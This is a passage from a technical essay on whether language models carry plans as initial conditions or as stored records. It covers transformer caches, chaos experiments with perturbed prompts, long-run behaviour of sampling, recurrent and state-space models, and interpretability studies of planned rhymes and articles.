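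Text from a user or a tool is an input in the ordinary sense. In Pakniyat's description of models that use tools, generation pauses when the model writes a tool call, an outside program runs, and the text jumps to a longer one when the result is added. The cache update treats these tokens the same way as the model's own. If a user types "and hoped that" after the newline, the cache is the same as if the model had written those words. Chat software usually marks who is speaking with special tokens, but the network processes these like any others.

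Even the prompt can count as input. If GPT-2 small processed the couplet prompt one token at a time, starting from an empty cache, the initial condition would be the same for every text, and the prompt would be a series of 16 inputs. Pakniyat criticizes earlier work on controlling models through prompts for treating the same text as a continuation in one place and as a changed starting state in another. Both descriptions are legitimate, but they use different starting times. For a plan that forms at the newline, it makes sense to start there.

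### What one token can carry

A GPT-2 token carries at most log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits, while its entries in the cache take up nearly 19,000 times as many.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in information, because the text determines the cache and a 16-token prompt contains at most 250 bits. The cache adds results that the network has already computed from the text, and these could include a plan for the rhyme.

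In principle, 15.6 bits are enough to identify the rhyme, since "night" is one vocabulary entry. But the token after the newline also has to be a sensible next word. If "and" and "but" fit equally well, the choice between them could convey one bit about the plan. The wording reveals more as the line goes on, and someone who reads "and hoped that dawn would end the" can guess "night" without access to the cache. Sampled tokens could therefore carry information about the plan forward to the rhyme, although they carry little of it at the start of the line.

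### The token or the string?

Jan K's post also started a dispute about which of these objects is the state. It proposes a "semiotic physics", in which the laws of motion govern signs instead of particles. It defines a single token as the state and the sequence of tokens as the trajectory. The transition rule takes the whole trajectory and returns probabilities for the next token. A footnote calls this rule Markovian, although that term normally means that the next step depends only on the present state.

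A commenter objected that the state should be the whole sequence, so that a trajectory would be a list of sequences, each one token longer than the last. Another pointed out that if the token is the state, the process isn't Markovian. Jan K replied that the mathematics is cleaner with tokens as states, and compared the process to higher-order systems, where the present value alone is still treated as the state even though the next step also depends on how the system reached that value.

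This reply fails because a pendulum is also a higher-order system, whose state includes its velocity as well as its angle. In a discrete-time system, the state has to include as many past values as the rule uses, which for GPT-2 small is up to 1,024 tokens. The analogy therefore leads to the commenter's position that the state is the string in the context window.

The post's main example also counts against treating the latest token alone as the system's state. An OpenAI model called ada simulated coin flips, restricted to the tokens 0 and 1. After writing the same symbol four or five times in a row, it continued to write that symbol with high probability. A long run of zeros and a mixed sequence can both end in 0, but the probabilities for the next flip differ. Another commenter gave the example of a model writing the digits of pi. In 3.1415, the first 1 is followed by a 4 and the second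 by a 5.

A single token would be a complete state only for a much simpler model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. The follow-up post *a note on semiotic physics* describes the trajectory as the prompt plus the output so far, and distinguishes the network from the loop that repeatedly writes to a "prompt-state". This comes close to treating the string as the state.

One commenter raises a different problem for the string. Suppose a model tells a story about a princess and internally represents her dress as blue, but the story never mentions the color. The text is at best a "rendering" of the state. As with the planned rhyme, the string can be enough to recompute the color without containing it. The commenter also suggests that the model may have left the color undecided until somebody asks.

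### Small changes to the prompt

If generation is a dynamical system, we can ask how much a small change to the starting point affects the later text. Jan K expected that after small changes, some prompts would lead to similar continuations and others to very different ones. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured this effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small 28-layer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

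They gave the model prompts such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They then added a small random vector to the prompt's embeddings and compared the runs with and without it. They chose a vector size between 0.00025 and 0.0005 so that the change would be larger than the computer's rounding errors but too small to alter the first token of the answer. They used greedy decoding, so any difference between the runs had to come from the starting point.

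In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens. The change was detectable only in the hidden states, where the distance between the runs sometimes shrank. Once their tokens differed, the runs quickly moved apart.

Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a sign of chaos. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby trajectories grows on average as:

d(t) ≈ d(0) · exp(λt)

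Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. But they found sudden jumps where this formula predicts steady growth, and the formula generally fitted their data poorly, so they relied mainly on the number of tokens before the first difference.

In their explanation, attention amplifies the change until it is large enough to alter a token. The same pattern could arise without any growth. Suppose the perturbation always shifts the gap between the two highest logits by about 0.001. This makes no difference when the gap is 0.5, but it can change the token when the gap is 0.0005. If a gap that small occurs once in 500 tokens, the runs will agree for 500 tokens on average and then separate. This explanation fits at least as well with the fact that the distance sometimes shrank before the jump.

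Jaca and colleagues also conclude that the distant future is "discovered on the fly" rather than encoded in the tokens. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they measured distances between runs and didn't test whether any particular later content survived. If one run of the couplet produces "and hoped that dawn would end the night" and the other "and prayed that dawn would end the night", the runs diverge at the second word although the rhyme was fixed throughout. The comparison of trajectories also used only one model. When the researchers sampled at temperature 0.6, the regular structure they had found in the last layer's trajectories broke down.

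### When the prompt leaves the attention window

Jaca and colleagues also tested how the change reaches later tokens. They let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, itself included, and varied w. They used a perturbation of size 0.0001, below the range they used elsewhere.

When w was 1, information couldn't pass between positions and the runs stayed together. With very small windows they separated almost immediately, and with large ones they separated reliably but later. At some intermediate window sizes, the runs never separated during the experiment.

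Jaca and colleagues explain these stable runs in two steps. A medium-sized window contains enough unchanged text to keep the perturbation from altering the first few tokens. Once the runs have produced enough identical tokens to fill the window, it no longer contains the perturbed prompt, so the runs can no longer separate.

The second step puts the moment too early. The first generated tokens are identical in both runs, but their hidden states still carry traces of the perturbed prompt, just as the newline's cache entries can keep traces of "fright" after the software drops that word. In their paper on very long texts, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, give the number of recent tokens that can affect a prediction through L such layers:

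W = 1 + L · (w − 1)

With 28 layers and a window of 100 tokens, the end of the prompt can affect predictions up to 2,772 tokens later, whereas Jaca and colleagues' explanation implies a limit of 99. Their explanation would be correct if the software cut the text to the last 100 tokens and recomputed everything from those.

Their conclusion can still be right. If both runs choose identical tokens for all 2,772 steps, everything that can still affect the next token is the same in both, so they can never diverge under greedy decoding. The perturbation may also have become too weak to matter long before that, because attention mixes it with unchanged text at every layer. But stability over a few hundred tokens doesn't guarantee that a run will remain stable.

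With a limited attention window, the perturbation has only a limited number of steps in which to change a token. A larger window keeps the prompt accessible for longer, so two candidate tokens will probably come close enough in probability for the perturbation to change which one is chosen. With full attention, even token 500 can attend directly to the perturbed prompt, whereas a pendulum's motion in mid-swing does not depend directly on its release angle.

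Restoring the prompt's original keys and values after 50 identical tokens would test whether the model relies on this access. If the runs still separate at the same place, the difference has already passed into the keys and values of later tokens. If they no longer separate, the model was still depending on the prompt.

### Why greedy decoding ends in a loop

Another problem with calling greedy generation chaotic is that a chaotic trajectory never settles into a cycle, while Pakniyat proves that greedy generation with a finite context window eventually must. The number of possible contexts is finite, so a long enough run must return to one it has already visited. Because the rule is deterministic, the same text then follows again, and the run cycles forever.

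The proof assumes that the software drops the oldest token and recomputes the cache from the remaining text. But the argument also works for a program that keeps old cache entries, as long as its memory is finite and so has only finitely many possible contents.

The guarantee has little practical meaning, though, because GPT-2 small has about 10^4,814 possible contexts and the proof only shows that the first repetition comes within that many steps. The guarantee can't explain loops that begin after a few dozen tokens, although Pakniyat calls the repetitive loops of greedy decoding a direct consequence of this result. Even if we chose each context's successor at random, the first repetition would typically take around 10^2,407 steps. Early loops must come from what the model has learned, such as ada's tendency to continue a run of identical coin flips.

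With random sampling and the same finite window, the text forms a Markov chain. Pakniyat shows that this chain has at least one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over contexts that a further step leaves unchanged. An argument that Blumer and colleagues use for recent tokens gives a stronger result. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so the model could write any 1,024-token text from any starting point. The prompt's influence must therefore fade eventually, though at low temperatures this could take longer than any real system will run.

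### Texts of unlimited length

This argument depends on the model losing access to old text. Blumer and colleagues, at Google Research, asked what happens when the model keeps access to all of it. They asked partly because models sometimes seem to "lock in" to a good or bad approach to a problem, and they wanted to know whether such a state could influence a model forever.

They began with a transformer that has one layer, one attention head and no information about position. For such a model, the order of earlier tokens doesn't matter. The complete state consists of the current token, the number of tokens so far and the share of each vocabulary entry among them. If P(t) is the list of shares after t tokens, the next token changes it as follows:

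P(t+1) = P(t) + (e − P(t)) / (t+1)

Here e is a list with a 1 for the new token and zeros elsewhere. After 999 tokens, one more can change a share by at most 0.001. The shares are therefore nearly constant over a short stretch, and the model behaves like a Markov chain with fixed probabilities. Blumer and colleagues use π*(P) for the proportions in which tokens would appear if that chain ran for a long time.

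The history slowly drifts toward these proportions. But as it drifts, the model's probabilities change, and so do the proportions. In the long run, the shares follow the equation:

dP/dt = π*(P) − P

The tokens are still random, but the equation is deterministic because the randomness averages out over many small steps. The t in this equation is roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each unit of t multiplies the text's length by about 2.7. Going from 1,000 tokens to about 2,700 takes one unit, and so does going from 2,700 to about 7,400.

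A model with just two tokens shows what temperature does. Let x be the share of token 1 minus the share of token 2, and let a be a positive number that sets how strongly the model favors the token that has been more common. The equation becomes:

dx/dt = tanh(a·x/τ) − x

If the temperature τ is greater than a, x always goes to zero, and the two tokens end up equally common whatever the prompt was. If τ is less than a, the balanced state is unstable. When τ is half of a, one token eventually makes up about 98 percent of the text. Both the prompt and chance affect which token it is. If a 10-token prompt contains eight copies of token 1, the next token has about a 0.92 probability of being token 1, but a few unlikely draws early on could still lead to token 2 dominating the text.

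The starting point can therefore affect the output indefinitely when the temperature is low. In this model, it shifts the probabilities for the next token, and the sampled token then becomes part of the history and shifts later probabilities further.

### One threshold for each model

In a transformer with several layers, token shares are not enough, because the same word stores different keys and values in different contexts. Blumer and colleagues therefore replace P with η, the distribution of all the cache vectors stored so far. (This η is unrelated to the function that produces the logits.) The number of vectors grows with the text, but each vector has a fixed size, so one can describe how they are distributed at any length. The equation has the same form as before:

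dη/ds = Γ(η) − η

Here s is the slow, logarithmic time, and Γ(η) is the average distribution of new cache vectors when the model runs with the history held at η. If the model also has layers that attend only to recent tokens, the analysis tracks the last W tokens separately, with W given by the formula above.

The main theorem is that every transformer in this class has a temperature above which η approaches the same limit for every prompt. The layers contain no loop, so the history can feed back on itself only through the sampled tokens, which are added to it. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature, so a high temperature makes the choice of token less sensitive to the history. Above the threshold, Γ brings any two histories closer together, and the difference between prompts shrinks toward zero.

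However, no single threshold works for all models. To prove this, Blumer and colleagues built a model with three tokens arranged in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each token becomes more likely when the next one in the circle is rare. The only balanced state, in which all three are equally common, is unstable. For any given temperature, the model can be built so that the tokens' shares never settle. For example, multiplying the output embeddings by 10 cancels the effect of a temperature of 10, leaving the model's probabilities unchanged.

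This example also shows that a trajectory that never settles does not necessarily retain information about the prompt. In the numerical solution that Blumer and colleagues plot, trajectories from different starting points approach the same cycle.

The theorem establishes that a threshold temperature exists, but doesn't give its value for any real model. The threshold could be so high that the output is useless, since very high temperatures make all tokens almost equally likely. At a temperature of 10, Krishnamurthy's "cat", "ball" and "car" would have probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The theorem also doesn't cover GPT-2 small, because the proof requires attention over a history of any length and GPT-2 small has learned positions for only 1,024 tokens. Below the threshold, the theorem doesn't establish whether the prompt's influence disappears or lasts.

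### An answer of ordinary length

Even when the prompt's influence eventually disappears, it can last much longer than an ordinary answer. In the two-token model with a temperature of 2a, the text must quadruple in length for a small imbalance to halve. If the first 1,000 tokens split 60 to 40, the expected split is still about 55 to 45 after 4,000 tokens and 52.5 to 47.5 after 16,000.

Attention in a trained model can preserve the influence of single tokens for even longer. A prompt token whose attention score is 10 points higher than every other token's receives half of the total weight even when there are about 22,000 other tokens. The proof relies on scores having an upper limit, so a long enough text will eventually outweigh any one token, but that limit may be high.

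Analyzing infinite runs also ignores that answers end. A real model usually writes a token that tells the software to stop, and the second line of a couplet lasts about eight words. The theorem describes the distribution of cache vectors over an endless text, so two models could have the same limit even if one plans its rhymes and the other improvises them. When GPT-2 small is about to write "night", 16 of the 23 positions in its cache still belong to the prompt, and these long-run results don't show which positions the network is using.

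## Recurrent networks and state-space models compared

A transformer about to write "night" can still attend to the newline, so the newline's influence on the rhyme doesn't have to pass through the words in between. In a recurrent neural network (RNN), there is no other route. An RNN updates a hidden vector h with every input x:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

The vector has the same length after ten thousand tokens as after ten, and f has the same weights at every step. When an RNN generates text, x(t) is the latest token and h(t−1) contains everything the network retains from earlier tokens. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) describes this kind of state as a compressed representation of the context, with the tokens as inputs.

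An RNN therefore has a complete state and a single transition rule by design. Changes to the state must have the effects the rule predicts, because anyone with a copy of the network can run the rule on the altered state. How much later states depend on input varies with the network and the task.

The remaining criterion is that the system doesn't use its starting state again after leaving it. Each update of an RNN replaces the previous vector, so the newline's vector no longer exists by the time the network reaches "the". That vector can affect the rhyme only through the information that the updates have preserved.

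But they can preserve a lot. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) recall the "latch" problem of the 1990s, in which a network must retain one bit from early in a sequence until much later. A transformer looks the bit up, while an RNN can keep it in a part of h that every update copies unchanged. That part works like the thermostat's dial setting. An RNN could store "night" in the same way and read it at every word. This design makes the initial-condition account plausible for RNNs, but we still have to examine their trajectories.

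### Networks trained to move an arm

Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, did this with RNNs trained to reproduce the muscle activity of two reaching monkeys. The monkeys made 27 kinds of reach, some of them curved around barriers. During preparation, each 300-unit network received six constant inputs that depended on the coming reach and a hold signal that was the same for every reach. The researchers derived the six inputs from the monkeys' recorded preparatory activity. All the inputs then stopped, and the network had to produce the muscle activity on its own.

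To find out how it did so, the researchers looked for fixed points. A fixed point is a state that the transition rule leaves unchanged, like that of a pendulum hanging still. Near a fixed point, a small deviation d changes almost linearly:

d(t+1) ≈ J · d(t)

The matrix J contains the derivatives of f at the fixed point. Its eigenvalues show how quickly deviations in different directions grow or shrink and whether they rotate.

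In the networks that Sussillo and colleagues trained with a penalty on complexity, one fixed point governed all 27 reaches. The prepared states lay far from it. Just before muscle activity began, they all shifted toward it in a similar way, then circled it in the same direction, with a size and phase that depended on the reach. Most deviations from the fixed point died out quickly, but a handful lasted longer, with time constants of roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds, and at least three of these rotated. A weighted sum of the units' firing rates turned the rotations into muscle commands.

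Because the network has a single fixed point and deviations from it decay this fast, it gradually loses the information about which reach it was making. To store each plan as a lasting record, it would need a separate stable fixed point for each reach, just as a latch needs one for each value of its bit. The prepared state in this model therefore meets all five criteria for an initial condition.

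Networks trained without the penalty reproduced the muscle activity equally well, but they had many approximate fixed points and resembled the monkeys' neurons less. Across the ten patterns that model and neurons shared most closely, the average correlation was 0.74 for the simple network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for four alternatives. One alternative was an untrained network with the same inputs, so those inputs alone don't explain the resemblance.

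Schimel and colleagues object that models like this one assume preparation from the outset. If the reach-specific inputs end when the movement starts, the prepared state has to determine the reach. Sussillo and colleagues left out sensory feedback for practical reasons, but found the same basic solution when they added a simple form of it.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2022), in *See and Copy*, trained a motor network of 1,024 units that received the position and velocity of a simulated arm throughout the movement. One step before the arm moved, the network's activity predicted the coming movement with an average error of 0.129 radians, or about 7 degrees. They cut off this feedback while the network repeatedly drew a diamond. It still drew roughly the right shape but gradually drifted from the target location, so the feedback mostly corrected errors. However, another network supplied a new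 plan for each side of the diamond, so a prepared state accounted for at most one straight stroke.

### State-space models

Classical RNNs are slow to train because step 500 has to wait for the result of step 499. State-space models (SSMs) make the update linear in the state:

h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + B(t) · x(t)

Linear updates combine into a single larger update, which lets a computer process many steps in parallel. In early SSMs for text, such as S4, A and B are the same for every token. Selective models, such as Mamba, compute them at least partly from the current token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the version in Mamba-2 as:

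h(t) = exp(Δ(t) · A) · h(t−1) + Δ(t) · B(t) · x(t)

Here A is a negative number, and the network computes Δ(t) and B(t) from the current token. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old state, while a Δ of 2 keeps about 14 percent and gives the new token 20 times as much weight. The model could therefore learn to keep its state almost intact through a filler word and to clear most of it when the subject changes.

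The matrices vary from step to step, but the transition rule stays the same because the same weights compute the matrices from x(t) every time. In a transformer's layers, by contrast, the rule changes with depth regardless of the input. The complete state of an SSM consists of the h vectors of all layers, plus additional information in some models. Mamba-3's update also uses the previous token's input, so its state must include that input as well as h, just as the pendulum's state must include its velocity as well as its angle.

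SSMs thus meet the same three criteria as RNNs by design. How much the starting state affects what follows depends heavily on the text, since one token with a large Δ can erase most of that state. Whether the starting state continues to influence the model depends on how long the model preserves the relevant part of it.

### A fading value and a cached one

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1 and follows the rule h(t) = 0.9 · h(t−1) + x(t). After 20 steps:

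h(20) = 0.9^20 · h(0) + 0.9^19 · x(1) + … + 0.9 · x(19) + x(20)

The starting value contributes 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If every input is 1, the inputs contribute about 8.8, so the starting value makes up just over 1 percent of the total. A later layer could multiply h by eight to restore the starting value to its original size, but this would amplify everything else too.

A value of 1 in a transformer's cache is still 1 after 20 tokens, and its contribution equals its attention weight. If its score equals those of the 20 later tokens, the weight is 1/21, or about 0.05, which is less than the recurrence preserves. If its score is 5 points higher than theirs, the weight is about 0.88. Each new token has its own query, so the weight can be near zero at "and" and near one at "the", whereas a value that has faded in the recurrence above can't recover.

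A selective model can slow the fading down. With a factor of 0.999, for instance, 98 percent of the starting value is left after 20 steps. A state of several numbers can also delay its effects. Dadwal, in *The Illusion of State*, proves that what remains after k steps in a linear SSM is proportional to k^(m−1) · ρ^k. Here ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and m is the length of the longest chain in which one component feeds the next at that eigenvalue. The simplest chain has two components:

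h₁(t) = 0.9 · h₁(t−1) + h₂(t−1)

h₂(t) = 0.9 · h₂(t−1)

If h₂ starts at 1 and h₁ at 0, h₁ rises to about 3.9 after ten steps and is still at 2.7 after 20. The source and sink units in Schimel and colleagues' simulated cortex work in a similar way: their activity has no visible effect at first and a larger one later. A single Mamba-2 layer can't do this because it multiplies every number in its state by the same factor, and none of those numbers affects the others.

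### Attention as a recurrence

Some forms of attention are themselves recurrences. Suppose an attention head skips the exponential and the normalization, and weights each value v(j) by the dot product of the query q(i) and the key k(j). Its output can then be rearranged:

output(i) = Σ (q(i)·k(j)) · v(j) = (Σ v(j)·k(j)ᵀ) · q(i), with both sums over all j ≤ i

The sum in brackets, which we can call S(i), doesn't contain the query. The head can therefore build it up one token at a time:

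S(i) = S(i−1) + v(i)·k(i)ᵀ

If keys and values have 64 numbers each, v(i)·k(i)ᵀ is a 64-by-64 matrix, so S has 4,096 entries regardless of the number of tokens. The ordinary cache of one head grows by 128 numbers per token and is larger than S after 32 tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* credits Katharopoulos and colleagues with showing that transformers with linear attention are, in a precise sense, recurrent networks. Lahoti and colleagues treat linear attention as the simplest member of a family that also includes Mamba-2, which adds decay.

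Softmax attention prevents this rearrangement because it uses the exponential of the dot product s = q·k:

exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …

The term s can be split into a part for the query and a part for the key, as above. Splitting s² would require the products of all pairs of numbers in the key, and splitting s³ would require the products of all triples. The series never ends, so no finite table gives exactly the same result for every query. The software therefore stores the keys themselves.

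Softmax also makes the weights non-negative and sum to 1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* shows that this limits which systems a single attention head can imitate without help from other components. For small swings and short time steps, a pendulum's next angle is roughly twice the present angle minus the previous one. Predicting it this way requires a positive weight on the present angle and a negative weight on the previous one, which softmax can't produce.

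Linear attention has a complete, fixed-size state S and a single update rule, but it never removes anything from S. When the network reaches "the", S equals what it was at the newline plus the contributions of the later tokens. A query that matches the newline's key can still retrieve the newline's value, although tokens with similar keys will mix their values into the result. A plan in S could therefore work as a stored record just as easily as a plan in a key-value cache.

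### What the recurrent form doesn't guarantee

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that the SSMs S4 and Mamba, despite being recurrent, have a limit that transformers share. They can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that highly parallel circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Tracking the order of five objects through every possible series of reshufflings lies outside this class, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An RNN can do it with one layer.

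Part of the difficulty is that order matters. Swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same two swaps in the opposite order. But Mamba multiplies each number in its old state by a separate factor, and such multiplications give the same result in any order. (The inputs it adds do carry some information about order, so this is an intuition and not the proof.)

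Merrill and colleagues also trained models on sequences of up to about 20 actions, drawn from three sets of 60 actions each. One set contained the reorderings of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For each length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. The RNN needed only one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, even on an easier set that TC0 can handle in theory, so the proof doesn't fully explain their difficulties.

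The h vectors are still a complete state of S4 or Mamba in the sense used for the pendulum, so the word "illusion" doesn't apply to them. But with a fixed number of layers, these models can't always compute the state of the objects that the text describes. This limit may hardly matter for a planned rhyme, because keeping "night" available for eight tokens doesn't involve a long series of changes.

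Merrill and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first applies a nonlinear function at every update, which turns the SSM into an RNN and makes it harder to train in parallel. The second computes a full matrix A(t) from the token, so the token for a swap can produce a matrix that exchanges two entries of h. A one-layer model with the second change learned the task.

More recent SSMs have added less general versions of this second change. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, so an update can rotate parts of the state as well as shrink them. This helps with parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), because a half turn at every 1 reverses the sign of the state. Mamba-2 can't do this because its factors lie between 0 and 1. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing. But rotations in a plane also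 give the same result in any order. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore adds reflections, which improved on standard Mamba-3 at tracking reshufflings of five objects.

Gated DeltaNet, a descendant of linear attention, can use reflections too. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this version:

S(t) = α(t) · S(t−1) · (I − 2β(t) · k(t)·k(t)ᵀ) + v(t)·k(t)ᵀ

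I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and the network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the token. The update multiplies the value stored under k by α · (1 − 2β). When β is 1/2, the new value replaces the old one completely. When β is above 1/2, the old value changes sign. As β approaches 1, the expression in brackets for the key (1, −1, 0)/√2 approaches a matrix that swaps the first two columns of S and leaves the third unchanged, like a swap of the first two of three objects.

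Unlike plain linear attention, this design can delete the newline's value once the network has used it. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does this for a planned word.

### Designs that combine or extend the two

Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify recurrent transformers by whether activity feeds back through depth, from one input step to the next, or both. They also compare the number of tokens with the number of recurrence steps, which are computations that must happen one after another. The table shows some of their examples.

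| Recurrence over | Several tokens per recurrence step | One token per recurrence step | Several recurrence steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | looped transformers | no example found | no example found |
| Steps | block-recurrent transformers | linear attention, DeltaNet, Mamba | DeltaProduct |
| Depth and steps | recurrent memory transformers | the feedback transformer of Fan and colleagues | COCONUT |

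The classification isn't entirely consistent. Mozer and colleagues define a recurrence step as a dependency that rules out parallel training, yet linear attention and Mamba can train in parallel.

**Hybrids** combine layers that are recurrent over steps with ordinary attention layers. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues report that at a text length of about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer uses 512 megabytes of memory and a Gated DeltaNet layer uses about 1 megabyte.

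A hybrid's complete state consists of its attention layers' caches and its recurrent layers' S tables, and one rule updates both. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a division of labor in which attention retrieves earlier information and the recurrent layers track a changing state. This division concerns what the layers can do, so it doesn't establish where a trained hybrid would keep a plan. As with the other models, changes to the state have predictable effects and the importance of new tokens varies. But the hybrid can still access its starting state, because the attention layers keep the newline's keys and values even if the recurrent layers overwrite what they stored from it.

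**Looped transformers** apply the same layers repeatedly, which removes the problem that each layer has its own rule. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) uses the update:

H(k) = F(H(k−1) + E), with H(0) = 0

H contains the vectors at all positions, k counts the loops, and E contains the token embeddings. The starting state H(0) is the same for every text, so the differences between texts come entirely from E, which the model adds again at every loop. The trajectory therefore depends on input throughout if E counts as an input. If E is instead part of the state, that state is complete, one rule updates it, changes to it have predictable effects, and nothing new enters during the loops. But E then acts like the thermostat's dial, which the system uses at every step. Without this repeated addition, a looped model could start from its embeddings and not use them again.

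Looping also doesn't let a transformer pass a state from token to token indefinitely. Mozer and colleagues explain that each updated state still has to be higher in the stack than the one before, so more loops only delay running out of layers. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* avoids this limit in training by using as many loops as there are swaps in the example.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which one part processes the text in parallel and a recurrent part passes a vector from each token to the next. On a task involving reshufflings of five objects, with sequences eight times as long as those in training, the model was right 97 percent of the time, while an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers was right less than 1 percent of the time. When the model passed its vector forward only once every four tokens, accuracy on sequences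 of length 64 fell from 100 to 20 percent. The model's complete state includes the caches as well as this vector. The same rule updates that state with new input at every token, and changes to the state have predictable effects, but the network can still read earlier entries from the caches.

**Continuous feedback** replaces the sampled token with a vector. In COCONUT, by Hao and colleagues, the model feeds its own internal vectors back as input for several steps before it processes another token. Unlike a single token, such a vector could carry a detailed plan from the network's last layer back to its first. No text or random number enters during these steps, so the model runs as an autonomous system. It starts from a complete state and follows one rule, and changes have predictable effects, much like Sussillo and colleagues' network after its inputs stopped. But COCONUT is still a transformer,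 so each step can also attend to the keys and values from which the sequence started.

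## Planned words in language models: starting states or stored records

A transformer keeps the newline's keys and values, so it can attend to them at every word of the second line. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does this, and the best-known is the rhyme experiment by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's activity with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large number of **features**, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to one recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model wrote the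 second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar and colleagues report that adding activity for "green" could make the model end the line with that word, even though it doesn't rhyme.

Both of these second lines begin with "His hunger was", so the text was the same with and without the intervention when the model chose the fourth word. The difference between "like" and "a" must therefore have come through keys and values. The experiment is compatible with two explanations. The difference could have come straight from the newline, in which case the plan was a stored record. It could also have come from the entries at "His" and "hunger", which had taken up the plan earlier, and then the plan was a starting state whose effect had moved on.

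Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from a closed model, and that Lindsey and colleagues didn't analyze the activity at the last word of the first line. In other models, that word mattered a great deal.

### When a decoded word counts as a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* defines planning by two conditions. **Future-token encoding** requires a feature that promotes a word the model hasn't written yet. To check this, the researchers multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix and look for the later word among the highest-scoring tokens. **Precursor influence** requires that the feature also affect the text leading up to that word. To check this, they subtract the feature's direction from the residual stream at one position and let the model continue. The next token and at least one word between it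 and the planned word must change, and the planned word must disappear.

Suppose a feature at the newline promotes "night". If subtracting it changes the whole line from "and hoped that dawn would end the night" to "but no one heard her call for help", the model was planning. If subtracting it changes only the last word, the feature fails this test for planning.

The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features that promote "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which in Python takes an expression ending in "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was already active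 when the model was about to write a comma earlier in that line. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

A model could store the rhyme sound at the newline, read it once at "the", and still fail this test, even though a record made before the line began determined the rhyme. A model that passes could be reading the newline at every word, or it could have read the plan at "and" and carried it forward. The definition therefore distinguishes planning from improvisation, but not starting states from records.

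### Planning one word ahead

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning similarly. The representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. For instance, a model may already represent "Austin" after "The capital of Texas". But it can predict "is" without knowing the answer, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't cause it to write "is", and this wouldn't count as planning.

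Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". Of the 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an". All the models did well on "a", which is much more common, and the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a". Performance on "an" improved with size and was above 80 percent in the 14-billion-parameter model. When given the correct article, the models generally produced the expected noun more than 60 percent of the time, so an inability to produce the noun was not the main reason the smaller models failed.

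At the word "is", the researchers found features that promote "accountant". Setting these features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where it had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

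Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the direction for "accountant" just happens to raise the score of "an" directly, which would involve hardly any planning. They repeated the interventions while freezing all the model's other features. The effects became much weaker, so the "accountant" features must work partly through others, such as features that promote "an". The researchers got similar results for the choice between "is" and "are" before a number, but not for the choice between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", where they found few planning features.

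This is good evidence that a planned word can influence the word before it. But the plan and its effect on the article occur in the same forward pass, where features for "accountant" activate features for "an" in later layers at the same position. The experiment doesn't show whether the next pass uses the stored plan or recomputes the noun from the description. Rhymes are a better test because the plan has to last for several words.

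### Where models hold a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In the larger models, the researchers saw little planning at the start of the second line. Later in that line, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. These features directed attention to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound were active, and attention copied that sound into the second line.

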